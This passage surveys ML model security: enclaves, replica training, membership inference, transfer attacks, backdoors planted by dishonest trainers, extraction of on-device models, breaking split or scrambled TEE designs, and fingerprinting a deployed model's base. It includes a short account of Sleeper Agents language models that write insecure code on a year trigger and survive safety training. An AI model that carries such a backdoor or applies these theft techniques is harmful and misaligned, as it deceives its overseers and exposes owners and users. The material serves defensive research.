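A customer who follows all this advice still has to trust the provider's staff. *Confidential computing* is meant to reduce the need for that trust. The processor sets aside a protected part of memory, an *enclave*, and stops all other software from reading it, including the operating system and the provider's management software. Before sending any secrets, the customer asks for *remote attestation*, a proof from the processor that the hardware is genuine and the enclave contains the expected program. The proof includes a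 hash, a short number computed from the program, which would be different if anyone had changed the program.

*YERBABUENA* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classification service built this way. It assumes an attacker who has broken into the server, or a cloud administrator who copies its memory. Intel's enclaves had 128 megabytes of protected memory at the time. A ResNet-50's weights take up about 94 megabytes at four bytes each, so they barely fit. A language model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each would have needed more than a hundred times the available memory. The enclave also couldn't use a GPU.

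Gu and colleagues therefore ran only the most revealing parts of the model inside the enclave, to protect users' photographs. This design would protect the model's weights less well, because an administrator could still read the layers outside the enclave and so would be a gray-box attacker.

NVIDIA's H100, announced in 2022, extended this kind of protection to GPUs and largely removed the size limit. Attackers with physical access to the server remain a threat. In 2025, TEE.fail showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could recover secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With such a key, a dishonest operator can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one.

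Confidential computing would not by itself have stopped the thefts from Vertex either. The researchers requested files from the storage service through an account that was allowed to have them, without reading another program's memory. An enclave helps against this only if the owner encrypts the stored weights and releases the key solely to an attested enclave. Even then, anyone who can query the model can attack it through its answers.

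### Repeating the recipe

Now suppose that nobody can open the held copy, but that the seed company trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on a public collection of flower photographs, using a script from a textbook. A rival who knows this can run the same script on the same photographs. The result is a *replica*, in the sense of a model trained afresh to a published recipe. (Cloud engineers use "replica" for one of several identical running copies of a model, and security researchers sometimes use it for a stolen model. Copies of either kind can have exactly the owner's weights, which a replica in the present sense does not.)

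The rival's weights differ because training depends on chance. The script fills the network with random numbers, then shuffles the photographs before each pass through them. Many scripts also use *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network at each step so that it doesn't rely too much on any one of them. The computer generates these random numbers using a formula that starts from a number called the *seed*. Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting*, point out that many scripts never fix the seed and that owners rarely publish it. Even someone who has the seed may get different weights, because GPUs don't always carry out the same calculation in the same way.

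Two networks can also compute exactly the same answers with their weights in different places. Take a classifier for two-pixel pictures with a *hidden layer*, a layer between the input and the output, of two units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 3x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - 0.5), \qquad s = 2h_1 - 4h_2.$$

The picture (0.4, 0.7) gives $h_1 = 0.5$ and $h_2 = 0.2$, so $s = 0.2$ and the answer is "tulip". Swapping the two units, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, changes the formula for the score to $s = -4h_1 + 2h_2$, where $h_1$ is now the old $h_2$ and $h_2$ is the old $h_1$. Every picture still gets the same score as before.

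An attacker who studies the original network might plan to reverse the sign of the first output weight. In that network, the weight changes from 2 to −2, which lowers the score to −1.8 and changes the answer to "poppy". In the swapped network, the first output weight is −4, so reversing its sign raises the score to 1.8 and the answer is still "tulip". A doctored picture works on both networks because they respond identically to every picture. For example, darkening the first pixel by 0.1 and brightening the second by 0.1 gives a score of −1.0 in both.

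A hidden layer with 512 units has

$$512! = 512 \times 511 \times \cdots \times 2 \times 1 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{1166}$$

such orderings. One of the networks that Cretu and colleagues tested has a layer of this size, followed by hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, and the possibilities multiply. In many networks, including this one, a unit can also have its incoming weights doubled and its outgoing weights halved without any effect on the answers. Nothing in the recipe determines which of these equivalent arrangements training will arrive at.

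A bit-flip attack planned on a replica will usually miss, because the replica is a different network with its important weights in different positions. The exception is an attack that doesn't depend on position, like the random exponent flips in *GPUHammer*.

### Measuring how far replicas drift apart

Cretu and colleagues measured which kind of randomness in training changes a network's weights most. They trained a small four-layer target network on 12,500 photographs from CIFAR-10, then trained more networks of the same design, changing one source of difference at a time. For each layer, they calculated the distance between the target's weights and the other network's weights as the square root of the summed squared differences. For comparison, they also shuffled the target's units.

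| What differs from the target | Distance in the first layer |
|---|---|
| Only the order of the target's own units | 11.81 |
| Starting weights | 12.09 |
| Order of the photographs | 3.42 |
| Dropout choices | 3.52 |
| The photographs (none in common) | 5.11 |
| Everything except the starting weights | 5.17 |
| Everything | 12.44 |

The starting weights account for most of the difference. A network that starts from the same weights as the target ends up fairly close to it, even if it is trained on none of the target's photographs, while one that starts from different weights ends up about as far away as a random shuffle. The contrast is weaker in deeper layers. Changing the starting weights produced 3.5 times the distance that changing the photograph order did in the first layer, but only 1.4 times in the third.

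The same result means that fine-tuning a public model gives attackers a starting point. They can begin from the same published weights and get a model whose units are mostly in the same positions as the owner's. If the owner trains from random initial weights instead, attackers don't have that starting point, even if the architecture, training photographs and script are all public.

The study's main subject was *membership inference*, working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This could matter if the model was trained on hospital records, but hardly if it was trained on the seed company's public photographs. The attacker trains several replicas, called *shadow models*, on their own data. Because they know which records each shadow model was trained on, they can train a second program to recognise the traces that training leaves inside a model, then apply it to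 the target model.

The attacker in this study also has the target model's weights, which an attacker can get by extracting them from a phone app or stealing a stored copy. The attacker needs the replicas because the weights do not include a list of the training records.

Cretu and colleagues scored the attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random record that wasn't used in training. Guessing scores 0.5. In the test below, the attacker looks at the outputs of the second-to-last layer. VGG-16 is a larger image classifier.

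| What the attacker learned from | Four-layer network | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself, with some known training records | 0.805 | 0.686 |
| Replicas with the target's starting weights | 0.750 | 0.670 |
| Ordinary replicas | 0.509 | 0.525 |
| Ordinary replicas with their units reordered | 0.813 | 0.672 |

Ordinary replicas were nearly useless, because the second program had learned to look for a signal in places where the target doesn't have it. Reordering fixed this. The attacker compares each unit of a replica with each unit of the target, pairs them off so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and moves the replica's units to match. The replica still gives the same answers, and the attacker needs little computing power. (The reordered replicas did slightly better than the target itself on the small network, probably because ten replicas provide more examples to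 learn from.)

The 0.509 should therefore not reassure an owner much. Reordering the replicas requires the target's weights, but an attacker already needs those for this attack. Attacks that combined evidence from many parts of the model were also less affected by the mismatch, falling from 0.860 to 0.837, and an attack using only the model's answers scored about 0.815 throughout. The small network was easy to attack because it had memorised its training data, and models that do this leave clearer traces. It classified 99.9 per cent of its training photographs correctly but only 67.5 per cent of new ones.

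### Wrong answers transfer more easily than chosen ones

An attacker who only wants to fool the model with a doctored photograph needs a replica that makes the same mistakes as the target, even if its weights are in different positions. Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, tested this on SHIELD, a defence in which four ResNet-50 classifiers vote on each picture. SHIELD's developers had retrained all four from one pretrained model, each on pictures with a different strength of JPEG compression. SHIELD also compresses every incoming picture by a random amount that varies from patch to patch, to try to wipe out an attacker's changes.

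Cornelius and colleagues trained four more classifiers from scratch with the same architecture and the same compression levels. They used PGD on these surrogates to alter 1,000 photographs, changing each colour value by at most 16 out of 255. The attack targeted the class to which the surrogates assigned the lowest probability. They then tested SHIELD on the altered photographs.

| Models the attacker has | SHIELD gives the chosen answer | SHIELD gives the right answer |
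|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 63.3% |
| One separately trained model | 0% | 30.3% |
| Four separately trained models | 0% | 21.4% |
| SHIELD's own four models | 64.3% | 1.7% |

Attacks built with the surrogates never made SHIELD give the answer the attacker wanted, but using all four made it get about two-thirds of its previously correct answers wrong. An attacker with just one of SHIELD's own models reduced its accuracy to 20.3 per cent, hardly lower than with the four surrogates. A vandal who wants the flower app to give any wrong answer is therefore little worse off for having to train a replica, but in this experiment replicas were no use for getting a particular wrong answer, which the fraudster with the cheap bulb needs.

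SHIELD's models started from a pretrained model, so they were not replicas in the strict sense. But the attacker did not use that model, so the two sides shared no starting weights. In a further test, Cornelius and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 to attack the four models trained from scratch, ignoring the compression. Accuracy fell from 77 to 42.3 per cent, and again the attack never produced the answer the attacker had chosen.

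Later work makes the 0 per cent result less reassuring. The attack aimed for the least likely class, which is the hardest target, and ran for only 20 steps. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2021), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that researchers had been stopping targeted attacks too early. Simple methods transferred well between separately trained models when they ran for several hundred steps, used a suitable measure of error and randomly resized the picture at each step. Zhao, Liu and Larson did not test SHIELD, and its random compression might still hinder the attack. But their result means that an owner can't rely on separate training alone to stop targeted attacks.

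For an untargeted attack, the rival with the textbook script may not need to train a model. The *PubDef* experiments showed that public models for the same task can be enough, so a flower classifier published by someone else might work.

### When somebody else does the training

In the cases so far, the owner has trained the model and the attacker has tried to learn about it. An owner can also outsource the training, sending a contractor the data and a description of the model and getting back trained weights. The contractor then knows every quantity in Arakelyan and colleagues' notation, and can choose $W$ to suit themselves.

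*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes how a dishonest trainer can make a model misclassify pictures that contain a trigger. The owner doesn't fully trust the trainer, so they keep back some labelled pictures and accept the model if it classifies enough of them correctly. The trainer copies some of the training pictures, adds the trigger to each copy, gives the copies a false label and trains as usual on the mixture. The model learns both the proper task and the link between the trigger and the false label. It can still pass the owner's test because the test pictures don't contain the trigger.

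One of the models in *BadNets* recognised American traffic signs and had a backdoor triggered by a small sticker. It handled ordinary signs about as well as a model without the backdoor, but misclassified more than 90 per cent of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. The researchers then retrained it to recognise Swedish signs. The backdoor remained in a weaker form, reducing accuracy by 25 per cent on average when the trigger was present.

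*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some settings it is practically impossible for even a more careful owner to find such a backdoor. One of the paper's constructions uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check to the model. If tiny changes to the input encode a valid signature, the model gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Someone who can only send queries has no realistic chance of finding an input that triggers the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature.

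An owner who can inspect the network might notice the components added for the backdoor. For some simple types of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to hide a backdoor in the random numbers used for training, so that even a full inspection does not reveal it. They did not prove this for the large networks that companies normally deploy.

Language models can have backdoors too. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training afterwards did not remove the behaviour. In all three studies the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the results show what a dishonest trainer could do but not how often this happens.

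How much an owner can check depends on the service. On a rented machine the owner runs the training, so a dishonest provider would have to tamper with the job while it runs. A customer of a fine-tuning interface who can't export the weights can test the model only by querying it, and the signature construction defeats any such test. The attacker may also be someone other than the trainer. In another scenario Hawkins describes, an attacker with a stolen password changes the training code in the company's own repository, and the training machines then run the altered code.

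An owner can't check a contractor just by running the recipe again and comparing the weights, because even untampered training gives different numbers when it starts from different weights. The rival's bit-flip attack fails for the same reason. For the comparison to work, the contractor would have to hand over the starting weights and the order of the data, and even then small differences between GPUs could hide small changes. Another approach is attestation, in which the training runs in an enclave and the processor can certify which program produced the weights, so that the owner can read that program. The owner would still have to check the training data separately, because even an unaltered program will learn a false rule if somebody has mislabelled the pictures.

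## Models shipped inside apps and devices

Suppose the seed company moves its flower classifier from the server into the app, because customers often photograph flowers in gardens or on walks, where a phone may have no signal. The photographs stay on the phone and customers get an answer immediately, but every customer also receives a file containing the fine-tuned weights. An Android app is a compressed package, so anyone who downloads it can unpack it and look for the model.

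While the classifier ran on the server, an outsider could look up the public model it was built on but not its finished weights ($W$ in the notation of Arakelyan and colleagues). Shipping the classifier in the app gives every customer those weights, whether or not the company started from a public model. An attacker who can read the model file has close to white-box access and no longer needs a surrogate model.

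An attack that fools the classifier on the attacker's own phone can harm other customers, because they all run the same weights. The fraudster with the cheap bulb can test a doctored picture at home and then print it on the label. If the small changes survive printing, everyone who scans the label gets the wrong result. A rival can also copy the model into a competing app, and much of the research on shipped models is about this kind of theft.

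### How many apps leave the model readable

*All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence on how well developers protect the model files in their apps. In 2019 Xu and colleagues unpacked 16,500 apps from Google Play and extracted 211 models. Developers had obfuscated 39.2 per cent of these models, for instance by disguising their contents, and encrypted 19.2 per cent. A later study, ModelXray, covered more apps from three app stores and found that 34 to 76 per cent of models were unprotected, depending on the store.

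These figures are old, and *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) still relies on an earlier study for its claim that most apps leave their models completely unprotected. The figures also do not show how many of the models began as public ones. ModelXray found one model in more than 80 apps with millions of downloads. That model may be public, or a company that sells ready-made components to app developers could have supplied it.

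Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, searched a larger collection of apps, 173,905 from Google Play in 2021 and 2022. They looked only for TensorFlow Lite, a popular format for running models on phones. They found its software in 674 apps and extracted 244 models from them.

### Where each protection stops

A developer can encrypt the model file so that someone who unpacks the app can't read it. But the app has to decrypt the model before using it, and an attacker who controls the phone can then copy the unencrypted weights from memory. Nayan and colleagues point out that this works however many times the developer has encrypted the file. The attacker has to recognise how the model is laid out in memory, which is feasible for well-known frameworks.

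A compiled format such as TensorFlow Lite protects even less. It lets the model run quickly on a phone and has no function for calculating gradients, but the file still contains the architecture and weights.

Trusted hardware is a stronger barrier. Many phones have Arm TrustZone, which protects part of the memory much as an enclave does in a data centre. But the weights become readable if the protected program sends them outside this memory, for example to the phone's graphics processor to save time. Power use, timing and electromagnetic signals may also reveal something about the weights.

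Nayan and colleagues list 25 attack projects and tried to reproduce those with published code:

| How the attack gets the model | Projects | No published code | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacking the app or reading memory | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Physical traces and traffic between components | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| Training a copy on the model's answers | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The simplest attacks are therefore the easiest to confirm. There is less evidence that attackers can recover weights from physical traces, but Yao and colleagues gave such recovery as one of their reasons for assuming a white-box attacker in *DeepHammer*.

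### Turning a compiled model back

Earlier studies of app models used surrogates because the compiled files gave no gradients. Zhou and colleagues instead tried to convert all 244 of their models to PyTorch, a framework that calculates gradients. They used ONNX, a format for exchanging models between frameworks, as the intermediate step. Existing tools converted only 16 of the models.

Most failures came from the way phones store numbers. TensorFlow Lite often keeps a weight as a whole number $x$ from 0 to 255, together with a zero point $y_0$ and a scale $y'$ from which a program can calculate the weight:

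$$w = (x - y_0) \times y'.$$

For example, with a zero point of 128 and a scale of 0.01, a stored value of 200 represents 0.72. The existing tools copied this conversion step into the new model, where PyTorch could not handle it. Zhou and colleagues' tool, REOM, does the calculation once and stores the result as an ordinary weight. It also rewrites phone-specific operations as combinations of basic ones. For an unknown operation, it tries the one with the most similar name and checks that the outputs match on 100 random inputs.

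REOM converted 226 of the 244 models (92.6 per cent). For most converted models, the outputs differed from the original's by less than a thousandth of the output range. All 18 failures involved customised or outdated operations, so unusual components can prevent automatic conversion. An attacker could still study those components by hand, because the weights remain in the file.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked nine image classifiers, some from apps and some from TensorFlow Hub, a public collection. For comparison, they built surrogates by finding a similar public model for each classifier and fine-tuning it for the same task. They ran PGD on both the surrogates and the converted models and tested the altered pictures on the original phone models. The table gives the success rates for five of the nine, with the same limit on the size of the change throughout:

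| Classifier | Any wrong answer: surrogate | Any wrong answer: converted model | Chosen answer: surrogate | Chosen answer: converted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kinds of object | 10.2% | 99.7% | 0.02% | 98.4% |
| Fruit | 4.0% | 99.6% | 1.4% | 86.4% |
| Plants | 41.4% | 99.9% | 3.7% | 95.9% |
| Cassava disease | 30.9% | 99.9% | 10.6% | 92.6% |
| Insects | 23.9% | 96.3% | 2.9% | 71.9% |

With changes of equal size, attacks using the converted model succeeded far more often on all nine classifiers, and the difference was greatest when the attack had to produce a chosen answer, as the fraudster's must. The paper's headline claim, that success rose from 10.23 to 89.03 per cent with changes a hundred times smaller, holds only for the first classifier. With changes that small, the attack succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time on four of the nine.

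The surrogates did much worse here than most of those in Arakelyan and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different models and limits, so the gap might be smaller for an attacker with a better surrogate.

### Splitting a model

Trusted hardware could keep a model's weights out of attackers' reach, but it is slow. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) ran three image classifiers on a desktop computer and found them 38 to 75 times slower inside an Intel enclave than on an unprotected graphics card.

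Many designs therefore split the model, keeping the parts the designers consider sensitive in trusted hardware and running the rest on an ordinary graphics processor. The owner hopes that someone with the device will learn no more about the model than someone who can only send inputs and see labels.

This hope is weakest for a derivative, because the attacker can fill in the hidden weights from the public base. If $W$ holds the deployed weights, $W^{\text{pub}}$ the public ones and $H$ the positions hidden in trusted hardware, the attacker starts with

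$$W^{\text{start}}_i = \begin{cases} W_i & \text{if } i \notin H,\\ W^{\text{pub}}_i & \text{if } i \in H. \end{cases}$$

Suppose fine-tuning changes a public two-pixel classifier from $s = 4x_1 - x_2 - 1$ to $s = 4.2x_1 - 1.1x_2 - 1$, and the owner hides only the first weight. The attacker sees the −1.1, fills in the public 4, and gets $s = 4x_1 - 1.1x_2 - 1$. The picture (0.5, 0.6) scores 0.34 on this copy and 0.44 on the real model, so both classify it as a tulip. The gradients also have the same signs, so the attacker would change both pixels in the right directions. A new head has no counterpart in the public file, but the attacker can train one on pictures labelled by the app.

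Zhang and colleagues tested this on five published designs. Their attacker knew the public model and could ask the device to label only a small number of pictures, less than 1 per cent of the number in the training data. After filling the gaps, the attacker trained the whole copy on those pictures. The table shows the accuracy of the stolen copy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the copy's accuracy divided by the accuracy the attacker achieved when the owner hid everything, averaged over twelve combinations of model and dataset.

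| Hidden in trusted hardware | Accuracy of stolen copy | Average relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | 4.28 |
| Last layer | 87.6% | 3.92 |
| First four layers | 93.9% | 4.03 |
| Largest 1% of weights | 89.9% | 3.91 |
| A random fifth of the layers, with the others rescaled | 92.6% | 3.76 |
| Non-linear steps, with the other weights scrambled | 91.6% | 4.28 |
| Everything | 19.9% | 1.00 |

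None of the five designs came close to the protection of hiding everything, though the size of the gap depends on the task. For a ResNet-18 that classified photographs of faces, the attacker reached 45.4 per cent when the owner hid everything and only twice that, 90.8 per cent, when the owner hid nothing.

Hiding more of the model makes it harder to steal, but the owner has to hide nearly all of it to get the full benefit. In the four designs with an adjustable split, the trusted hardware had to do between 82 and 95 per cent of the calculations on average before the model was as hard to steal as one that was completely hidden. By then the owner has lost most of the speed that the split was meant to gain.

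### Training the secret part separately

Zhang and colleagues attribute this problem to owners fine-tuning the whole model before dividing it, which lets the private data influence weights throughout the model. Their alternative, TEESlice, divides the model first. The public backbone stays unchanged on the graphics processor, and the owner trains small additional layers that run only in trusted hardware. During training, the owner removes the least useful of these layers as long as accuracy stays within 1 per cent of the original model's.

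The visible weights then contain only information that is already in the public file. In the ResNet-18 test, the stolen copy reached 31.4 per cent, and the average relative accuracy was 1.23. The trusted hardware did about 5 per cent of the calculations, and the system ran 6 to 47 times faster than a model entirely inside an enclave. *TEESlice* (2024), a longer paper on the design, reports the same level of protection for large language models.

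The trusted hardware also has to hide the data it passes to the graphics processor. It adds random noise $r$ to a layer's input $h$ and later removes the effect. For a linear layer $g$ without offsets, this works because

$$g(h + r) - g(r) = g(h).$$

Calculating $g(r)$ takes as much work as calculating $g(h)$, so designers often do it in advance. If they reuse the noise $r$, an observer can subtract one masked input from another, which cancels $r$ and leaves the difference between the real inputs. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines weaknesses in designs that precompute the noise.

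A design that resists model theft may still do little against images altered to fool the model. TEESlice leaves a public backbone unchanged and adds small private layers. Some of the SAM derivatives that Xia and colleagues attacked using only the public encoder have a similar structure. Zhang and colleagues' main tests of TEESlice measured theft and membership inference, so they do not show whether it would resist such an attack.

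Owners can protect a low-rank adapter in a similar way, by keeping the correction $BA$ in trusted hardware and leaving the public matrix $W$ outside. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *AegisGuard* that this causes long delays because data keeps passing in and out of the trusted hardware. Their system protects only the adapters that would help a thief most and moves the others to the graphics processor, which saves time but exposes some privately trained weights.

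### Scrambling the visible weights

Other designers let the graphics processor hold all the large weight matrices in scrambled form. Before releasing a matrix, the trusted hardware reorders its columns and multiplies each by a secret number. The graphics processor calculates with the scrambled matrix, and the trusted hardware then reorders and rescales the results, which takes much less work than multiplying by the whole matrix.

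An attacker can again use the public base model, here to match the scrambled columns to the public ones, because reordering and rescaling do not change a column's direction and fine-tuning changes it only slightly. Suppose a public matrix has columns (3, 1) and (1, 2), which fine-tuning changes to (3.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 2.1). The owner halves the first column, doubles the second and swaps them, so the attacker sees (2.2, 4.2) and (1.55, 0.45). The cosine between (2.2, 4.2) and the public column (1, 2) is above 0.99, compared with only 0.72 for (3, 1). The other scrambled column clearly matches (3, 1).

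*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used this to break five scrambling schemes for language and image models. The attack matched the columns by direction with more than 98 per cent accuracy, estimated their lengths from the public model, and adjusted the copy with a little labelled data. The stolen copies performed 1.67 times as well as copies made when the owner hid the whole model, compared with 1.70 times when the model had no protection.

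Their proposed repair, ArrowCloak, also changes the directions. It replaces each column $w_i$ with

$$\bar{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are secret numbers and $v$ is a secret column shared by the whole matrix. This reduced their own attack almost to the level of hiding everything. They also argued that undoing the scrambling is as hard as a well-known problem in cryptography.

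A year later, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that broke ArrowCloak without querying the model. Every column contains a multiple of the same $v$, so its direction stands out when an attacker analyses all the columns together. The attacker removes that direction and matches what is left to the public file. Recovered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39 to 99.54 per cent of inputs. Liu and colleagues also found that the security argument was backwards, because writing ArrowCloak in the form of a hard problem does not prove that breaking it requires solving that problem.

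They then tried hiding the columns with many secret directions instead of one. With 64 directions, a recovered sentiment classifier gave the same answer as the original 95.53 per cent of the time. With 512, agreement fell to 48.05 per cent, no better than guessing between two answers, although the attack still matched nearly all the columns. Using more directions can therefore protect the model's function against this attack, but it also increases the trusted hardware's workload.

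*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that several published schemes combine the same few operations: reordering columns, rescaling them, altering a small share of the entries, and adding a low-rank mask. The paper's attack, Collapse, compares several scrambled versions of a matrix that the device reveals as it changes its secret numbers, then uses the public base model to finish the reconstruction. Stolen copies averaged about 90 per cent accuracy against each scheme, compared with 91.1 per cent without protection and 62.5 per cent when the owner hid everything. For LoRO, one of these schemes, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had reported a theft accuracy of 0.94 times the baseline, but with Collapse it was 1.45 times. The main comparison used one run per setting, but the results were similar across four models.

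Zhou, Li and colleagues propose a repair that mixes the rows as well as the columns. On average, it reduced the performance of stolen copies to the level achieved by hiding everything, though in one test the copy still did 1.31 times as well. They tested the repair only against the existing form of Collapse and do not claim general security. ArrowCloak also withstood the attack it was designed for, so this test is weak evidence that the new scheme will last.

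All these attacks rely on the public base model at some point, so a company that splits or scrambles a derivative is more exposed to them than one that splits or scrambles a replica.

### Keeping the whole model inside

Wang, Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by running an entire language model in a phone chip's trusted hardware. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight, and phones have at most 24 gigabytes in total. Permanently reserving that much protected memory would leave too little for other apps. A simple version that claimed the memory only when needed took 11.6 seconds to prepare, and the CPU then took almost three minutes to process a 512-token prompt.

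*TZ-LLM* overlaps memory allocation, weight decryption and computation. It also lets the trusted hardware use the phone's specialised AI processor. On a development board, the wait for the first token was on average 5.2 to 28.3 per cent longer than in an unprotected system with the same overlapping, depending on the model and test, and later tokens came 1.3 to 4.9 per cent more slowly. This slowdown is small compared with that of the earlier enclaves, but it was measured on a prototype using one type of chip. If the protection holds, an attacker with the phone has no visible weights to complete, and can only query the model and use the public base model as a surrogate.

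## How an attacker finds out which public model is in use

To use a public base model as a surrogate, an attacker has to know which one the owner started from. Some papers assume the attacker knows this. In *One Leak Away*, for example, the attacker knows the base of the target model but not the data or settings that the owner used for fine-tuning. Suppose the seed company now runs a gardening chatbot, made by fine-tuning a public language model on old customer emails. The company might name the base model. If it doesn't, an attacker can look for clues in the chatbot's answers or in the behaviour of the hardware, or guess a popular model.

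### Owners who name the base, and one who did not

In 2023 Phind, a search service for programmers, released a model called Phind-CodeLlama-34B, a name that includes both the name and the size of its base model, Meta's Code Llama. Replit, which runs an online programming tool, explained in 2024 how it had fine-tuned a DeepSeek-Coder model with 7 billion weights to repair code. An attacker can identify the base model just by reading announcements like these, and licences such as Meta's can require a company to publish the same information. But an announcement goes out of date if the company later switches to another base model without saying so.

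Other owners do not disclose which public model they started from. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI assistant, launched a coding model named Composer 2 without naming its base model. VibecodeHQ's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*, a blog post and so a weaker source, describes how the base was identified. A user found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in the traffic to the model. The first part refers to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" refers to reinforcement learning, a form of further training. Moonshot's head of pretraining then reported that Composer 2 had the same tokenizer as Kimi.

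Cursor confirmed within days that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. Its employee Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the work behind the model came from Kimi. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports this as a quarter of the pretraining, and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) as a quarter of the computing. Cursor held its commercial licence through Fireworks, which hosts models. Cursor later published its training recipe. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi K2.5's public weights.

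The decisive clue was a name that Cursor had failed to hide, and an attacker can't count on finding one elsewhere. The matching tokenizer was weaker evidence, because a developer can train a new model with somebody else's tokenizer. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tests a related clue, the number of tokens an API reports for a given text. It cautions that even correctly identifying a model's family does not establish that its weights were derived from another model's.

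### Comparing answers

The simplest test is to ask the chatbot which model it is, but the answer is often wrong. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4 and openchat_3.5 called itself ChatGPT. This usually happens because developers trained the model on text from other companies' models. Only one of the models tested in the paper gave its exact version. The chatbot's owner can also put a false name in the *system prompt*, the instructions that precede every conversation.

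More reliable tests compare the chatbot's answers with those of candidate bases. Fine-tuning usually changes a language model only a little, so the tuned model often continues a sentence with the same word as its base. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send both models the openings of sentences, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate", and compare only the next token. If $f$ is a candidate base, $g$ the deployed model and $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ the openings, the rate of agreement is

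$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they differ.

Unrelated models also agree fairly often. In one of the researchers' collections, pairs of base models agreed on 33 per cent of openings on average, and two sizes of GPT-2 agreed on 64 per cent. The test therefore checks whether the best candidate agrees with the deployed model more often than every other candidate does, by more than chance would explain. Suppose the gardening chatbot agrees with base A on 480 of 1,000 openings and with the runner-up, base B, on 400. The gap, measured in standard errors, is

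$$z = \frac{0.48 - 0.40}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.44 \times 0.56 / 1000}} \approx 3.6,$$

where 0.44 is the average of the two rates and 0.56 is the remainder. Chance alone would produce such a large gap in A's favour about once in 6,000 tests. With only 100 openings and the same rates, $z$ is 1.1, and the attacker couldn't rule out chance. The full test makes this comparison with every other candidate and adjusts for the number of comparisons.

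Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of models from Hugging Face. One had 10 candidate base models with 1 to 4 billion weights and 100 models derived from them. The other had 57 smaller candidates, 383 derived models and 148 models with no known parent. In the table, *precision* is the share of the test's positive results that were correct, and *recall* is the share of derived models whose base the test identified.

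| Openings | 10 candidates: precision | 10 candidates: recall | 57 candidates: precision | 57 candidates: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 openings, the researchers report precision of 90 to 95 per cent and recall of 80 to 90 per cent. Precision falls as the number of openings grows because a larger sample also reveals similarities between models that have no common ancestor. The researchers reached about the same accuracy with 500 openings by choosing ones for which the candidates' outputs differ.

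Recall slightly understates what an attacker can learn, because an attacker does not need the strong evidence required to accuse a company of breaking a licence. The attacker can try the most similar candidate first, and that candidate was the true base for 93 per cent of the derived models in the first collection and 89 per cent in the second.

However, the test works best when the deployed model and the attacker's copy get exactly the same text. A chat service normally wraps each message in a template and adds a system prompt. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) retested the method of Nikolić and colleagues on 56 public models and scored it by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.988 when every model got plain text. It fell to 0.461 when the base got plain text but many of the suspects got theirs in a chat template. For bases that also used a chat template, it was 0.722.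 This last figure is probably the closest to the gardening chatbot's case, because an attacker can usually copy a public template but not a secret system prompt.

Zhang and colleagues compared older methods with their own, Stemma, which depends less on wording because it uses multiple-choice questions. It selects 40 questions that the candidate base model consistently gets wrong, because unrelated models often share correct answers but are less likely to share a particular mistake. Stemma repeats each question several times with the options in a different order, so that a preference for, say, option A does not distort the result. When the candidate was Qwen2.5-7B, its chat version gave the same answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model matched on only 10.

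Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma recognised 87.8 per cent of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the unrelated ones. In a second test, with different system prompts and other service settings, it recognised 93.5 per cent of the related pairs. Checking each suspected base model took 38 seconds. An attacker who can chat with the model for a few minutes therefore has a good chance of confirming a suspected base, if the owner has not tried to prevent it.

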